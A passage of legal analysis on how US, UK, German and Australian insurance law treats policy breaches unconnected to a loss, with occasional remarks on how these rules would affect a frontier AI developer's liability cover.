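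The Florida wording does not specify whether the hazard that must increase is danger to the vessel in general or the particular danger that led to the loss. Before the legislature acted, a Florida court had held that breaking a pilot clause suspended an aircraft policy even though the breach had no causal connection with the accident. Gabel cites two Florida appeal decisions, from 1981 and 1983, that instead looked for a link with the actual loss.

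*Travelers v Ocean Reef Charters* (2021) concerned a yacht that sank in Florida during Hurricane Irma. The owner had broken a promise to employ a full-time professional captain and a crew member. The trial court applied strict compliance as a rule of federal admiralty law and found for the insurer. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida, followed *Wilburn Boat* and found no established federal rule about captain and crew warranties. It sent the case back for decision under Florida law, without needing to decide how much danger the missing captain had added.

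The same court came closer to that question in *Serendipity at Sea v Underwriters at Lloyd's* (2023). Hurricane Dorian had destroyed a yacht in the Bahamas, and this owner too had failed to employ a full-time captain. The court overturned a ruling for the insurer because a jury could reasonably decide that the lack of a captain had not increased the hazard. The dispute was largely about whether a captain would have protected the yacht better than the owner did, so deciding whether the breach increased the hazard came close to deciding whether it caused the loss.

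Wisconsin's statute is the only one here that accepts either link, increased risk or contribution to the loss. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes the provision, section 631.11(3), in full in *Fox v. Catholic Knights Insurance Society* (2003). A breach affects the insurer's obligations only if it still exists when the loss occurs and "either increases the risk" at that time "or contributes to the loss". Gabel objects that a statute of this kind lets the insurer choose its test, and that insurers will naturally choose increased risk. The contribution test then matters only in unusual cases, such as that of the Nebraska horse.

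In *Fox*, a father applied for $150,000 of life insurance and paid the first premium. Cover was to start once he had taken a blood test, but he died in a road accident on the morning of the appointment. His son's lawyers argued that the missing test had nothing to do with the accident, and the intermediate appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed because the statute concerns obligations under a policy already in force, and this one never began. The judges treated the insurer as having to show, once cover has started, that the breach increased the risk or contributed to the loss. An official comment on Wisconsin's jury instructions gives the lack of a night watchman as an example of a breach the statute addresses.

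### Lapsed certificates and aircraft

Aviation policies often require a pilot or aircraft to have current certificates, so insurers have had many opportunities to refuse claims over paperwork. Gabel found that most courts let them do so without proof of a causal link. Some courts did not mention their state's statute, and others decided that it did not apply.

In *Omaha Sky Divers v Ranger* (1973), a small aeroplane's brake failed on landing. The pilot's medical certificate had expired five months earlier, but his health played no part in the accident. Nebraska's Supreme Court still found for the insurer because it decided that the certificate requirement set the limits of the cover and was therefore outside section 44-358. This is hard to reconcile with the later decision on the driver's licence. The same court also held in *D & S Realty v Markel* (2010) that an insurer's label does not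 settle whether the section applies.

Colorado's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *O'Connor v Proprietors Insurance Co* (1985) for a different reason. An aircraft had missed the annual inspection it needed to keep its airworthiness certificate, and nobody knew why it had crashed. The court put the burden on the policyholder to show the missed inspection was irrelevant. It also gave weight to the inspection being a federal safety requirement. A dissenting judge replied that aviation has so many technical safety rules that insurers could almost always find a breach.

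In *Puckett v U.S. Fire Insurance Co* (1984), the Texas Supreme Court held that an insurer could not refuse cover because of a lapse that did not contribute to the accident. The aircraft's annual inspection was overdue, so its airworthiness certificate was no longer in effect, but pilot error caused the crash. The court relied on public policy because the Texas anti-technicality statute covers only fire insurance on personal property. Gabel notes that the decision also rejected an earlier Texas ruling against a pilot who had the skills to fly a twin-engine aircraft but not the formal rating.

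The Colorado and Texas courts reached opposite results on much the same lapse. One difference is that the cause of the Texas crash was known. The Colorado court did not rule out recovery for a policyholder who can prove that a missed inspection was irrelevant to the crash, but when a crash leaves little evidence, the burden of proof may decide the claim. A frontier AI developer could face the same difficulty if investigators cannot reconstruct what its system did.

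### Which statutes would protect an AI developer

A frontier AI developer's largest potential losses come from claims by other people, so the statutes that apply to liability insurance matter most to it. Three of the six statutes do not apply to liability insurance, apart from Florida's protection for shipowners.

| Statute | Insurance covered | Who must prove the link | Would it reach an AI developer's general liability cover? |
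|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 862.054 | Fire insurance on personal property | Probably the insurer | No |
| Iowa 515.101 | Insurance on real and personal property | The policyholder | No |
| Florida 627.409(2) | Ships, goods in transit and shipowners' liability | Probably the insurer | No |
| Nebraska 44-358 | Any policy | The insurer, in practice | Yes |
| New York 3106 | Any policy, except for marine navigation risks | The insurer, in practice | Yes |
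| Wisconsin 631.11(3) | Most policies with a link to the state, but not ocean marine | The insurer | Yes |

The Texas statute could help a developer whose servers burned, but not one whose model had helped someone attack a hospital. To be covered for the hospital's claim, a Texas developer would have to persuade a court to extend *Puckett* from aircraft to AI.

Under Nebraska law the developer would keep its cover unless its lapse had contributed to the attack. New York law would give less protection, particularly if the policy covered the developer's liabilities as a single kind of loss. A lapse that materially increased the risk of one sort of accident might then defeat a claim for another. A developer in New York would therefore benefit from a policy that listed, say, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as distinct kinds of loss. (A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training,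 that determine how it behaves.)

The developer's policy must also be connected with a state that has such a statute. The insurance chapter of the Wisconsin Statutes covers policies on business operations in Wisconsin, unless the parties negotiated the contract elsewhere and the Wisconsin operations are a minor part of the business. A company with its headquarters in California and one office in Madison would probably fall within this exception.

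Most of these protections apply only to direct insurance. Section 3108 of the New York Insurance Law (2014) excludes reinsurance from the article that contains New York's rule. *Scope of this part* (2023), in the Florida Statutes, has a similar exclusion, and the Wisconsin provisions that apply to reinsurance do not include section 631.11. A direct insurer might therefore have to pay a developer despite an unrelated lapse, while its reinsurer could still rely on the strict wording of the reinsurance contract.

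### Escape by choice of law

An insurer can also try to avoid a protective statute by choosing another state's law to govern the policy. The US Supreme Court made this easier for marine insurers in *Great Lakes Insurance v Raiders Retreat Realty* (2024).

Raiders Retreat's yacht ran aground off Florida and suffered about $300,000 of damage. Its insurer, Great Lakes, refused to pay because the owner had not had the fire-suppression equipment recently inspected or recertified, Insurance Business reported in *Supreme Court weighs in over insurance choice*. The accident involved no fire. The policy called for federal admiralty law, with New York law filling any gaps, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*.

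The owner, a Pennsylvania company, brought claims under Pennsylvania law for bad faith, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair trade practices. According to Justia's summary of the 2022 appeal, the trial court dismissed them because New York law governed the policy. The Third Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Pennsylvania, set this decision aside so that the trial court could consider whether applying New York law would offend a strong public policy of Pennsylvania.

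The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Third Circuit on 21 February 2024. It held that choice-of-law clauses in maritime contracts are presumptively enforceable, with narrow exceptions. For instance, a court may refuse to apply a clause that conflicts with a federal statute or one for which the parties had no reasonable basis, but a state's own public policy is not a sufficient reason. Justice Thomas agreed with the result and criticised *Wilburn Boat* for leaving so much of marine insurance law to the states.

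The dispute was about Pennsylvania's remedies for bad faith, and the Court did not rule on an anti-technicality statute. But its reasoning would probably allow a New York choice-of-law clause to displace Florida's rule on increased hazards. New York law is attractive to marine insurers because section 3106 does not affect warranties in marine insurance against the risks of navigation. An insurer can argue for strict compliance with such a warranty, so a yacht owner with outdated fire extinguishers may lose cover for hitting a reef. If Florida's statute had governed the Raiders Retreat policy, Great Lakes would have needed to show that the uninspected equipment increased the hazard.

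The record then went back to the Third Circuit in August 2024, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *No. 22-500*. The courts do not appear to have published a later ruling on whether Great Lakes must pay for the grounding. Other federal courts have already followed the Supreme Court's decision. The law firm Archer's *Supreme Court Holds Choice of Law Provisions in Maritime Insurer Contracts Are Presumptively Enforceable* (2025) reports that they have upheld choice-of-law clauses even where the chosen state had little connection with the dispute. The firm expects New York law to become a common default in marine policies.

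*Raiders Retreat* concerns federal admiralty law, so it would not directly govern an AI developer's liability policy. State courts would apply their own choice-of-law rules. Many states let a judge reject the law chosen in the contract if it contradicts a fundamental policy of a state with a much stronger interest in the dispute. A policyholder could argue that an anti-technicality statute expresses such a policy, but the outcome would be uncertain. An insurer that chose English law could also contract out of section 11 if it met the transparency requirements.

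Section 44-357 of the Nebraska Revised Statutes, *Policies; stipulations forbidden* (2021), prohibits insurers from issuing policies in Nebraska that adopt the law of another state or country. Together with section 44-358, this gives a developer insured in Nebraska the strongest protection of the six states against losing its cover over an unrelated lapse. But the prohibition applies only to policies issued in Nebraska, and an insurer could issue the developer's policy elsewhere.

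## Which policy terms the rule reaches

Causal-link rules protect policyholders against terms that reduce a risk, such as a requirement to fit a window lock against burglary, but usually not against terms that define what the insurer has agreed to insure, such as a clause limiting a policy to private cars. If a court decides that a term defines the cover, proving that the breach did not contribute to the loss does not help the policyholder.

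Many terms both guard against a kind of loss and define what the insurer agreed to cover. Suppose a car policy forbids the owner to hire the car out. She hires it out on weekdays, and one Sunday hail dents it on her drive. If the ban is a precaution against the accidents that hired cars have, breaking it could not have increased the risk of hail damage, and in the UK she would recover under section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015. If the ban describes the kind of car the insurer agreed to cover, she gets nothing.

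Section 11 does not apply to "a term defining the risk as a whole", a phrase the Act does not define. Gürses writes that any analysis of the section has to start by asking whether a term is of this kind, and that there is very little guidance on how to decide.

### What defines "the risk as a whole"?

The most detailed judicial discussion appears to be in the Singapore High Court's *Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation Limited v Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd* (2025) (*OCBC v Argoglobal*). The *Teras Lyza*, a jack-up rig (a platform with legs that it lowers to the seabed), capsized in June 2018 while under tow from Vietnam to Taiwan. The bank OCBC had lent money against the rig and claimed US$70 million from five insurers under a policy subject to English law.

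The insurers argued, among other things, that the rig's owners had broken three warranties. These required the owners to comply with all statutory or regulatory requirements related to seaworthiness, to follow standard operating procedures for moves, and to have a named firm check the tow and the crew's competence. Justice Kwek Mean Luck found no breach, but briefly considered whether the warranties would have defined "the risk as a whole". Two English barristers, giving expert evidence, agreed that no English court had yet interpreted that phrase but disagreed about its meaning.

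Steven Berry, the insurers' expert, thought that a term defines the risk as a whole if it would affect the insurer's overall assessment of the risk, for example when setting the premium. In his view, section 11 deals only with totally irrelevant breaches, such as a failure to install sprinklers in a factory that a typhoon later destroys.

Andrew Blackwood, the bank's expert, thought the phrase covers only terms so fundamental and extensive that they set the scope of the insurance generally, such as limits on place and use. The owners would have gone beyond such a limit if they had towed the rig somewhere other than its agreed destination or stopped on the way to drill.

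The judge leaned towards Blackwood's reading, though only on the basis of what the two experts had told him. He thought it fitted better with the Law Commissions' 2014 report, and the three warranties did not seem to him fundamental or extensive enough to define the risk as a whole.

One of the Commissions' examples was *Murray v Scottish Automobile and General Insurance Co*, which resembles the hail case. The owner had insured a vehicle for pleasure use but regularly hired it out, and it was damaged overnight in a garage between two days of hire. The court held that the insurer owed nothing, because the overnight parking was incidental to the commercial use. The Commissions thought that a policyholder like this should not recover. Insurers charge more for commercial vehicles, and a vehicle's use affects the risk in general rather than one type of loss.

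The Commissions' other example was a requirement about a ship's class, the rating that a specialist inspection body gives to the ship's construction and condition. This example is harder to reconcile with Blackwood's reading, because class does not limit where a ship goes or what it does. The Commissions included it because it has "an impact on the insurer's overall assessment of the risk", which is almost exactly Berry's test. The judge quoted this passage but did not explain how it fits the reading he preferred.

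Blackwood's reading still seems the better one. An insurer assessing a factory would surely want to know whether it had sprinklers, so on Berry's test a sprinkler warranty would define the risk as a whole, and section 11 would not help the owner even after a typhoon. Yet Berry gave this as an example of a breach that the section should excuse. The judge took Berry to mean that every warranty defines the risk as a whole unless it is blatantly irrelevant. But a warranty is relevant or irrelevant only to a particular loss, so nobody could classify the term until the loss had happened.

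Limits on place are hard to reconcile with Blackwood's reading, because section 11 expressly covers terms that reduce the risk of "loss at a particular location". Suppose a shipowner has worldwide cover on condition that the ship stays out of one war zone. The ship enters the zone, and its engine catches fire for reasons unrelated to the war. The owner could argue that the condition was a precaution against loss in one place, while the insurer could argue that it set the geographical limits of the cover. Neither the Act nor the Singapore judgment settles the point. The Texas court treated a limit on place as an ordinary condition when it made an insurer pay for the cotton picker found 150 miles from home, but an English court that accepted Blackwood's reading might not.

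In *Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd* (2026), decided on 19 March, the Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, reversed Justice Kwek's US$56 million award to OCBC. It held that OCBC had not proved that a peril of the seas caused the loss, or that recovering and repairing the rig would have cost more than its insured value. The appeal judges agreed with Justice Kwek that there was no breach of warranty, but expressly took no view on whether he had interpreted "risk as a whole" correctly. His preference for Blackwood's reading is therefore at most persuasive in Singapore and England.

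### When the policyholder has broken no promise

Texas courts draw a similar line by a different route, because the state's anti-technicality statute applies only to a "breach or violation" by the policyholder. The Texas Supreme Court's decision in *Bob Greene, as Next Friend of Lewayne Greene v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2014) depended on the meaning of "breach". Lewayne Greene had insured her house in Irving with Farmers. She moved to a retirement community on 30 June 2007 and told Farmers a few days later that she planned to sell the house. On 14 November a fire spread to it from a neighbour's house.

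The policy suspended cover once the house had been vacant for 60 days, and Farmers refused to pay. Both sides agreed that the vacancy had no causal connection with the fire damage. The trial court found for Greene, but the intermediate appeal court and the Supreme Court found for Farmers.

The Supreme Court reasoned that a person breaches a contract by failing to do something she promised to do, and Greene had never promised to live in the house. Moving out only triggered the vacancy clause, which set out what would happen to her cover. The policy insured a home in which the policyholder lived, so the court read the clause as extending cover for 60 days after she left. Greene could have paid extra for an endorsement (an addition to the policy) that covered longer vacancies, but she had not.

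Greene argued that this was absurd, because a policyholder who broke a promise could recover under the statute while she could not, though she had broken none. The court accepted that the argument had some appeal, but only if one ignored the rest of the policy. It considered the 60-day limit no more arbitrary than the dates on which a policy begins and ends. Farmers would have had to pay for a fire on the 59th day, even though Greene had already left.

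The comparison with policy dates is only partly convincing. An expiry date has nothing to do with danger, but an empty house has nobody in it to notice a fire or a burglar. Farmers offered to cover longer vacancies for an extra premium, which suggests that vacancy affected the risk. The clause controlled a hazard as well as describing the insured property.

The court also had to explain why *Puckett*, its own decision on the aircraft with the overdue inspection, did not help Greene. The policy in *Puckett* suspended cover while the aircraft lacked a current airworthiness certificate, so the two clauses worked in much the same way. The court said that Greene had committed no breach and that the vacancy clause was a material part of the cover, not a technicality. It added that the state's insurance regulator had prescribed the policy form, and that the regulator's specific choice outweighed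 the general public policy behind the statute.

Greene might have lost in the UK too, for other reasons. Section 11 does not require a broken promise, but a court could decide that a limit to occupied homes falls outside the section because it defines the risk as a whole, much like a limit on a vehicle's use. Otherwise, Greene would have to show that the vacancy could not have increased the risk of the damage. The parties' agreement that the vacancy did not cause the damage would not be enough, because somebody living in the house might have raised the alarm sooner.

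Federal courts applied the same reasoning to a lapse in paperwork in *RLI Insurance Company v. Marie Costello* (Fifth Circuit, 2017). Vandals damaged Costello's recreational vehicle while it was unregistered, and her policy excluded losses if the vehicle "does not have a valid motor vehicle registration at the time of the loss". The trial court held that there was no breach, so the Texas statute did not apply. The Fifth Circuit agreed in a very short opinion that is not binding precedent.

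A missing registration seems at least as technical as the lapsed certificate in *Puckett*, and seems unlikely to have contributed to the vandalism. The important difference was that Costello's insurer had written the registration requirement as an exclusion.

This difference in form should matter less in the UK. The Explanatory Notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* refer to "any warranty or other term" that relates to a particular type, time or place of loss. But Costello would still have to show that registering a vehicle tends to reduce the risk of such a loss. If it does not, section 11 does not apply and she loses because the term has too little to do with risk.

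### A term that limits the size of a loss

Some conditions make a loss smaller without making it less likely. In *Lonham Group Limited v Scotbeef Limited & Anor* (Court of Appeal, 2025), for example, a condition required a warehouse to use standard trade terms, which capped its liability to customers at £250 per tonne of goods and gave them nine months to bring a claim.

The warehouse never made the trade terms part of its contract with Scotbeef. Inspectors later found more than 102 tonnes of Scotbeef's meat unfit to eat, and Scotbeef claimed £395,588. Under the limit in the trade terms, the warehouse would have owed about £25,600.

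Trade terms cannot prevent mould, so whether section 11 applies depends on what counts as the "loss". If the loss is the ruined meat, complying with the condition would not tend to reduce the risk of it, so section 11 does not apply and the insurer can rely on the breach of warranty under section 10.

If the loss is the warehouse's debt to Scotbeef, which is what liability insurance covers, section 11 could apply, because complying with the condition would tend to reduce the risk of a large debt. The policyholder would then have to show that the absence of the trade terms could not have increased the risk of owing £395,588. It could not, because the terms would have cut the debt by more than nine-tenths. The insurer therefore wins on either meaning of "loss". Scotbeef could win only if "loss" meant the debt when deciding whether section 11 applies and the ruined meat when deciding what the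 breach could have affected.

In *Scotbeef*, the Court of Appeal dealt with section 11 in one sentence, saying that none of its scenarios applied without explaining why. In the High Court's *Scotbeef Limited v D&S Storage Limited & Anor* (2024), Judge Kelly had quoted the section but decided the case under the rules about information that a policyholder gives before the contract. Neither judgment records an argument by Scotbeef that section 11 saved its claim. The case is therefore weak authority on how the section treats terms that limit the size of a loss.

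Lonham owed Scotbeef nothing, although it would have faced a claim of about £25,600 if the warehouse had complied with the condition. Section 11 does not provide for partial payment, but an insurer can do so by writing the limit into its own policy. Lonham's underwriter, Joanna Weight, agreed under cross-examination that the firm could have written the important trade terms into the insurance contract, but explained that it relied instead on the standard conditions its customers used. Judge Kelly thought that writing the terms into the policy would have given Lonham the same protection. Lonham would then have paid up to £250 per tonne whether or not the warehouse had used the right trade terms, and the effect of a breach would not have been in question.

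Scotbeef also gave the High Court an example in which the breach has less connection to the claim. The warehouse takes on one new customer without the approved trade terms, and then a different customer, whose contract does include them, makes a claim. Scotbeef thought it absurd that the insurer could refuse this claim. Section 11 ought to prevent a refusal, because leaving the terms out of one contract could not have increased what the warehouse owed under another. However, Mrs Justice Dias's approach in *MOK v Argo*, which looks at the term as a whole, would let the insurer argue that trading on approved terms reduces what the warehouse owes to all its customers, including the one who claimed.

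### Rewriting a safety condition as a limit on cover

Whether a causal-link rule applies depends on the kind of term, so an insurer can try to avoid the rule by changing the wording. Suppose a trader without a night watchman loses his stock in a fire at noon. The table gives the likely result for four versions of the watchman requirement. It assumes a fire policy on movable goods, because the Texas Supreme Court left open in *Greene* whether the state's statute also covers buildings. It also assumes that the UK insurer has not contracted out of section 11.

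| Wording in the policy | Must the insurer pay in Texas? | Must the insurer pay in the UK? |
|---|---|---|
| "The policyholder will employ a night watchman" | Yes, because the breach did not contribute to the fire | Yes, because the breach could not have increased the risk of a fire at noon |
| "We do not cover any loss while the policyholder has no night watchman" | Probably not, because there is no breach | Probably, because section 11 is not limited to promises |
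| "This policy insures stock in warehouses that have a night watchman" | Probably not, because there is no breach | Unclear; probably yes on Blackwood's reading of "risk as a whole" |
| "Cover begins when the policyholder hires a night watchman" | Probably not, because cover never began | Probably not, because cover never began |

A clause's label is a poor guide to what the clause does. The policy in *Scotbeef* called the trading requirement a condition precedent, and the Court of Appeal classed it as a warranty as well. The court also said that the requirement would "act as an exclusion from cover" if the warehouse traded on terms the insurer had not approved. In *Greene*, the Texas Supreme Court repeated its earlier remark that exclusions and conditions are "two sides of the same coin". If a statute protects policyholders only when an insurer relies on a breach, insurers have a reason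 to write exclusions instead.

Insurers in the UK have another reason to present a safety condition as part of the description of the cover. The Court of Appeal held in *Scotbeef* that the transparency requirements for contracting out matter only when a term leaves the policyholder worse off than the Act would. If a court accepts that a watchman clause defines the risk as a whole, section 11 does not apply to it, so the insurer has not contracted out of the Act and does not have to point the clause out to the policyholder.

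Courts can limit this by looking at what a clause does. A judge could ask whether the clause guards against a particular danger, and whether the policy would still insure the same kind of thing without it. A warehouse remains the same kind of risk if it has no watchman, but not if the owner starts making fireworks there. Nebraska's Supreme Court has held that an insurer's label for a clause does not settle whether the state's statute applies. Looking past labels can also favour insurers. In *Greene*, the Texas Supreme Court decided that the vacancy clause set the scope of the cover, even though it appeared under the heading "Conditions".

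Legislatures can deal with the problem more directly by avoiding the word "breach", as the UK Parliament did in section 11, or by defining the protected terms by their function, as New York's statute does. A new law, including one for insuring AI developers, could also list the matters that define the risk, such as the insured activity, its location and the period of cover. It could require the insurer to prove that a disputed term belongs on the list.

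A regulator could also classify the terms in advance by prescribing the policy form. In *Greene*, the Texas Supreme Court deferred to the form, so a form that treated vacancy as a safety condition might have led to a different result.

A legislature could not sensibly extend a causal-link rule to every policy term. If it did, a driver could buy cheap private-use cover, run a taxi and still claim for any accident that had nothing to do with carrying passengers. Insurers would have to charge ordinary drivers more to cover the taxi drivers' claims.

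## How close the link between breach and loss must be

If a causal-link rule covers the term that a policyholder broke, the insurer's right to refuse the claim depends on how the breach and the loss are connected. Legislatures have chosen connections of very different strength. The main possibilities, from strongest to weakest, are:

1. The loss would not have happened without the breach. Lawyers call this but-for causation.
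2. The breach contributed to the loss, perhaps along with other causes. Texas and Nebraska use this link.
3. The breach raised the chance of the loss that occurred. This is one possible reading of Florida's rule on increased hazards.
4. The breach could have raised the chance of the loss that occurred. Section 11 of the UK's Insurance Act 2015 uses this link, and the policyholder has to disprove it.
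5. The breach raised the insured risk in general, even if it had no bearing on the loss that occurred. New York's statute works like this when a policy covers only one broad kind of loss.

The weaker the link, the more claims an insurer can refuse. Under strict compliance, the older English rule, it needed no link at all.

The first two links differ when a loss has more than one sufficient cause. Song repeats an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton in which two careless hunters shoot a walker at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed at once. The walker would have died even if only one hunter had fired, so neither shot is a but-for cause, although both contributed to the death.

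New Zealand's Court of Appeal rejected but-for causation in *New Zealand Insurance Co Ltd v Harris*, which Song also discusses. The policy on a tractor excluded losses while it was out on hire, and a fire destroyed it during a hire. Under a 1977 statute, the insurer must pay if the policyholder proves that the excluded circumstances did not cause or contribute to the loss. The court thought a simple but-for test would take away much of the statute's effect. A tractor on hire is usually somewhere it would not otherwise have been, so the hire would count as a cause of almost any accident that happened during it.

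### The unserviced sprinkler

Probabilities make the differences between the links easier to see. Suppose a warehouse owner promises to have the sprinklers serviced every year and misses a service. Later a fire destroys the stock. Let p1 be the chance that a fire of this kind destroys the stock when nobody has serviced the sprinklers, and p0 the chance when somebody has. The share of such losses that are due to the breach is:

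(p1 − p0) / p1

If p1 is 0.60 and p0 is 0.20, then 60 out of 100 such fires destroy the stock in warehouses with unserviced sprinklers. Servicing would have reduced this to 20. The breach therefore accounts for 40 of the 60 losses, or 67%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Civil courts in the UK and the US normally decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, so a fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not. A court that accepted these figures, and knew nothing else about the fire, could find that the breach contributed to the loss. The insurer would then win in Nebraska. It would also win in the UK, because the owner would be unable to show that the missed service could not have increased the risk.

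Now suppose the fire was fiercer, so that sprinklers would do less to control it. If p1 is 0.40 and p0 is 0.30, servicing would have prevented 10 losses out of 40, so the share is 25%. The breach probably made no difference, so the insurer would have to pay in Nebraska. In the UK it could still refuse, because the missed service raised the risk of this loss and Section 11 sets no minimum size for the increase. Even if p1 were 0.40 and p0 were 0.39, the owner would struggle to prove that the breach could not have increased the risk.

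If thieves steal the stock instead, the chance of theft is the same with or without the service, so the share is zero and the insurer has to pay under either test. It could refuse the claim only under a test of general risk, where it would be enough to show that the missed service raised the insured risk as a whole. Suppose one warehouse in twenty has a fire each year, and a fire destroys the stock with probability 0.60 without servicing and 0.20 with it. The yearly chance of losing the stock to fire is then 3% without servicing and 1% with it. If the yearly chance of theft is 2% in both cases, the missed service raises the chance of some insured loss from about 3% to about 5%, which would meet that test.

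| Loss | p1 | p0 | Share due to the breach | Can the insurer refuse under the contributed-to-the-loss test? | Can it refuse under the could-have-increased test? | Can it refuse under a test of general risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fire | 0.60 | 0.20 | 67% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fiercer fire | 0.40 | 0.30 | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theft | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% | No | No | Yes |

New York's special rule for policies that list distinct kinds of loss would change the last answer. If the policy listed fire and theft separately, the insurer would have to pay for the theft, because a missed sprinkler service does not make theft more likely.

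### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the right share only if the breach never prevents a loss that would otherwise have happened. This is a reasonable assumption for a neglected sprinkler, since neglect does not prevent fire losses. It is wrong for the Nebraska horse that lightning killed after its owner moved it to a place outside the cover. Moving the horse exposed it to lightning there but removed it from lightning at home. If both places were equally dangerous, p1 equals p0 and the formula gives zero, yet the horse would have lived if it had stayed at home. A breach can therefore be a but-for cause of a loss without having raised the chance of it, so but-for causation is not always the strongest link. Insurers could not sensibly charge more for such a breach.

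The result also depends on which facts go into the two probabilities. Suppose investigators find that the water main feeding the sprinklers had burst an hour before the fire. Even well-serviced sprinklers would have had no water, so p1 and p0 are now equal. The owner would win in the UK if the court counted the burst main among the circumstances in which the loss occurred.

If a court took account of every fact, p1 would be 1, because the loss did happen, and p0 would be either 0 or 1. The share would then be all or nothing, and the could-have-increased test would give the same answer as but-for causation. This is a more precise version of Merkin and Gürses's objection that the wording of section 11 leads courts back to causation.

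Courts are also reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone. Song describes an American accident case in which the evidence showed only that the defendant's buses used the route more often than anyone else's. The judge did not let the jury infer that one of those buses had caused the accident. By the same reasoning, an insurer with a figure of 67% would still need evidence about the particular fire, such as an expert's opinion that the sprinklers nearest to it had seized up because they had not been serviced.

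Neither section 11 nor the American statutes allow a court to avoid an all-or-nothing result by awarding part of the loss in proportion to the probabilities. If they did, the owner would recover a third of the loss after the first fire and three-quarters after the fiercer one. Song describes a similar proposal in personal injury law, under which the injured person would recover for the lost chance of avoiding the harm.

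### When nobody knows the cause

The burden of proof matters less when the evidence is good. If a court accepted the 25% figure for the fiercer fire, the policyholder would win whether the insurer had to prove contribution or the policyholder had to disprove it. The burden would decide the case only if the share were close to half.

Insurers rarely have reliable figures for a particular safety condition, and a serious fire can destroy the evidence. If investigators cannot tell where the fire began or whether any sprinkler opened, neither side can prove whether the missed service contributed to the loss. The party with the burden of proof then loses. That party would be the insurer in Nebraska and the policyholder in Iowa.

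There are reasons to put the burden of proof on either side. The policyholder controls the premises and the records, and usually knows more about the breach. If the insurer had to prove the link, a careless policyholder whose records burned with the stock might be better off than a careful one who had kept copies elsewhere. But the insurer chose the safety condition, presumably had reason to think it worked, and has claims data and professional investigators.

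An insurer could try to deal with missing evidence by requiring the policyholder to keep service records off site. Causal-link rules differ on whether the insurer could enforce this requirement. A Texas court would probably enforce it, as it would a promise to keep business records in an iron safe. Section 11 would probably not protect a UK policyholder either, because keeping records does not in itself reduce the risk of a fire. Nebraska's statute is much broader, and its wording suggests that the policyholder would be protected.

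Courts have sometimes accepted a weaker link because the cause was impossible to discover. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, which Song also discusses, a man developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after several employers had exposed him to it. No one could prove which exposure had triggered the disease. The House of Lords allowed the claim because each employer had materially increased the risk.

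In *Fairchild*, the court accepted proof of increased risk to help an injured person who would otherwise have received nothing from any of the employers who had exposed him. An insurer might argue that it too should only have to show increased risk when the cause is unknown, but in liability insurance this easier test could leave the injured person unpaid.

### Germany: reducing the payment for fault

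Germany's Insurance Contract Act considers both causation and how blameworthy the policyholder was. Section 28 applies when the policyholder breaks an obligation in the policy and the policy provides that the insurer need not pay. The insurer must still pay in full if the breach was merely careless, can reduce the payment according to the severity of the fault if it was grossly negligent, and can refuse the whole claim if it was deliberate. The insurer has to prove that the breach was deliberate, but the policyholder has to disprove gross negligence.

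Under German law, a policyholder can still recover, even after a deliberate breach, to the extent she proves that the breach did not affect whether the insured event happened or how much the insurer has to pay. The exception is fraud. Suppose the policy requires the warehouse owner to send in a service certificate every year, and she forges one to stop the insurer from cancelling. If thieves then empty the warehouse, the insurer could refuse the claim, although the forgery had nothing to do with the theft. Section 11 of the UK Act has no equivalent exception, though the UK has separate rules on fraudulent claims.

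Suppose the stock was worth £1 million, the owner missed a service without fraud, and a German court found gross negligence that justified halving the payment. She would receive the full £1 million after a theft. After the fiercer fire she would probably receive £500,000, because a judge there normally has to be convinced of a fact, and a 75% chance that the breach made no difference would probably not be enough. A UK policyholder would receive nothing for the same fire, and a Nebraska one would probably receive the full £1 million.

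German law takes a similar approach to a policyholder who makes the insured risk more dangerous during the policy. According to *Insurance law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the international law firm CMS, the insurer can reduce the payment in proportion to the policyholder's gross negligence, but only if the added danger caused the loss or affected its extent.

Section 28 also prevents an insurer from relying on a policyholder's failure to provide information after a loss unless the insurer has explained the consequences in a separate notice. The German insurer INTER's *Notification according to section 28, paragraph 4 VVG* is one such notice (VVG is the German abbreviation for the Act). An insurer cannot remove these protections from an ordinary policyholder in the policy, but the parties to a policy for a large commercial risk can agree otherwise.

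If a court can reduce the payment according to fault, it need not choose between excusing a serious lapse and leaving the policyholder with nothing. The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate the right percentage in advance.

### Australia: first the kind of breach, then the actual loss

Australian law starts with a broad test that favours the insurer, then lets the policyholder try to prove that the breach did not matter. Section 54 of the *Insurance Contracts Act 1984* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) covers acts and omissions by the policyholder or anyone else after the contract begins.

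The court first considers whether the act could reasonably be seen as "capable of causing or contributing to a loss" that the policy covers. If so, the insurer may refuse the claim. The section refers to "a loss", which need not be the one that happened. A missed sprinkler service can contribute to a fire, so if a policy covers both fire and theft, the insurer could at first refuse even a theft claim under this wording.

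The policyholder can then recover by proving that the act caused no part of the loss, which would be easy after a theft. If the act caused only part of the loss, the insurer must pay for the rest. Suppose a fire starts in the north hall of the warehouse and spreads to the south hall. Working sprinklers would have kept it out of the south hall but would not have saved the north hall. An owner who can prove this recovers for the north hall.

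Some acts, such as reporting a claim late, cannot cause an insured loss. The insurer must then pay, but can deduct an amount that fairly reflects the harm to its interests. For example, if a late report added $20,000 to the cost of the investigation, the insurer could deduct that sum.

The policyholder is also protected if the act was necessary for someone's safety or to preserve property, or could not reasonably have been avoided. An owner who shut off a sprinkler because it was leaking onto live electrical equipment could recover even if the lack of water then let a fire destroy the stock. Section 52 voids any attempt to contract out of these protections. The Act does not apply to marine insurance, which Song notes is still governed by a 1909 statute much like the UK's 1906 Act.

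The High Court of Australia's *Maxwell v Highway Hauliers Pty Ltd* (2014) shows how far section 54 extends. A haulage company's policy provided no cover while a vehicle was being driven by someone who had not scored at least 36 in a driver assessment called PAQS, or an approved equivalent. Two of its vehicles had accidents, and neither driver had taken a test. The insurers conceded that using untested drivers could not reasonably be regarded as capable of causing the losses, and that it had not harmed their interests.

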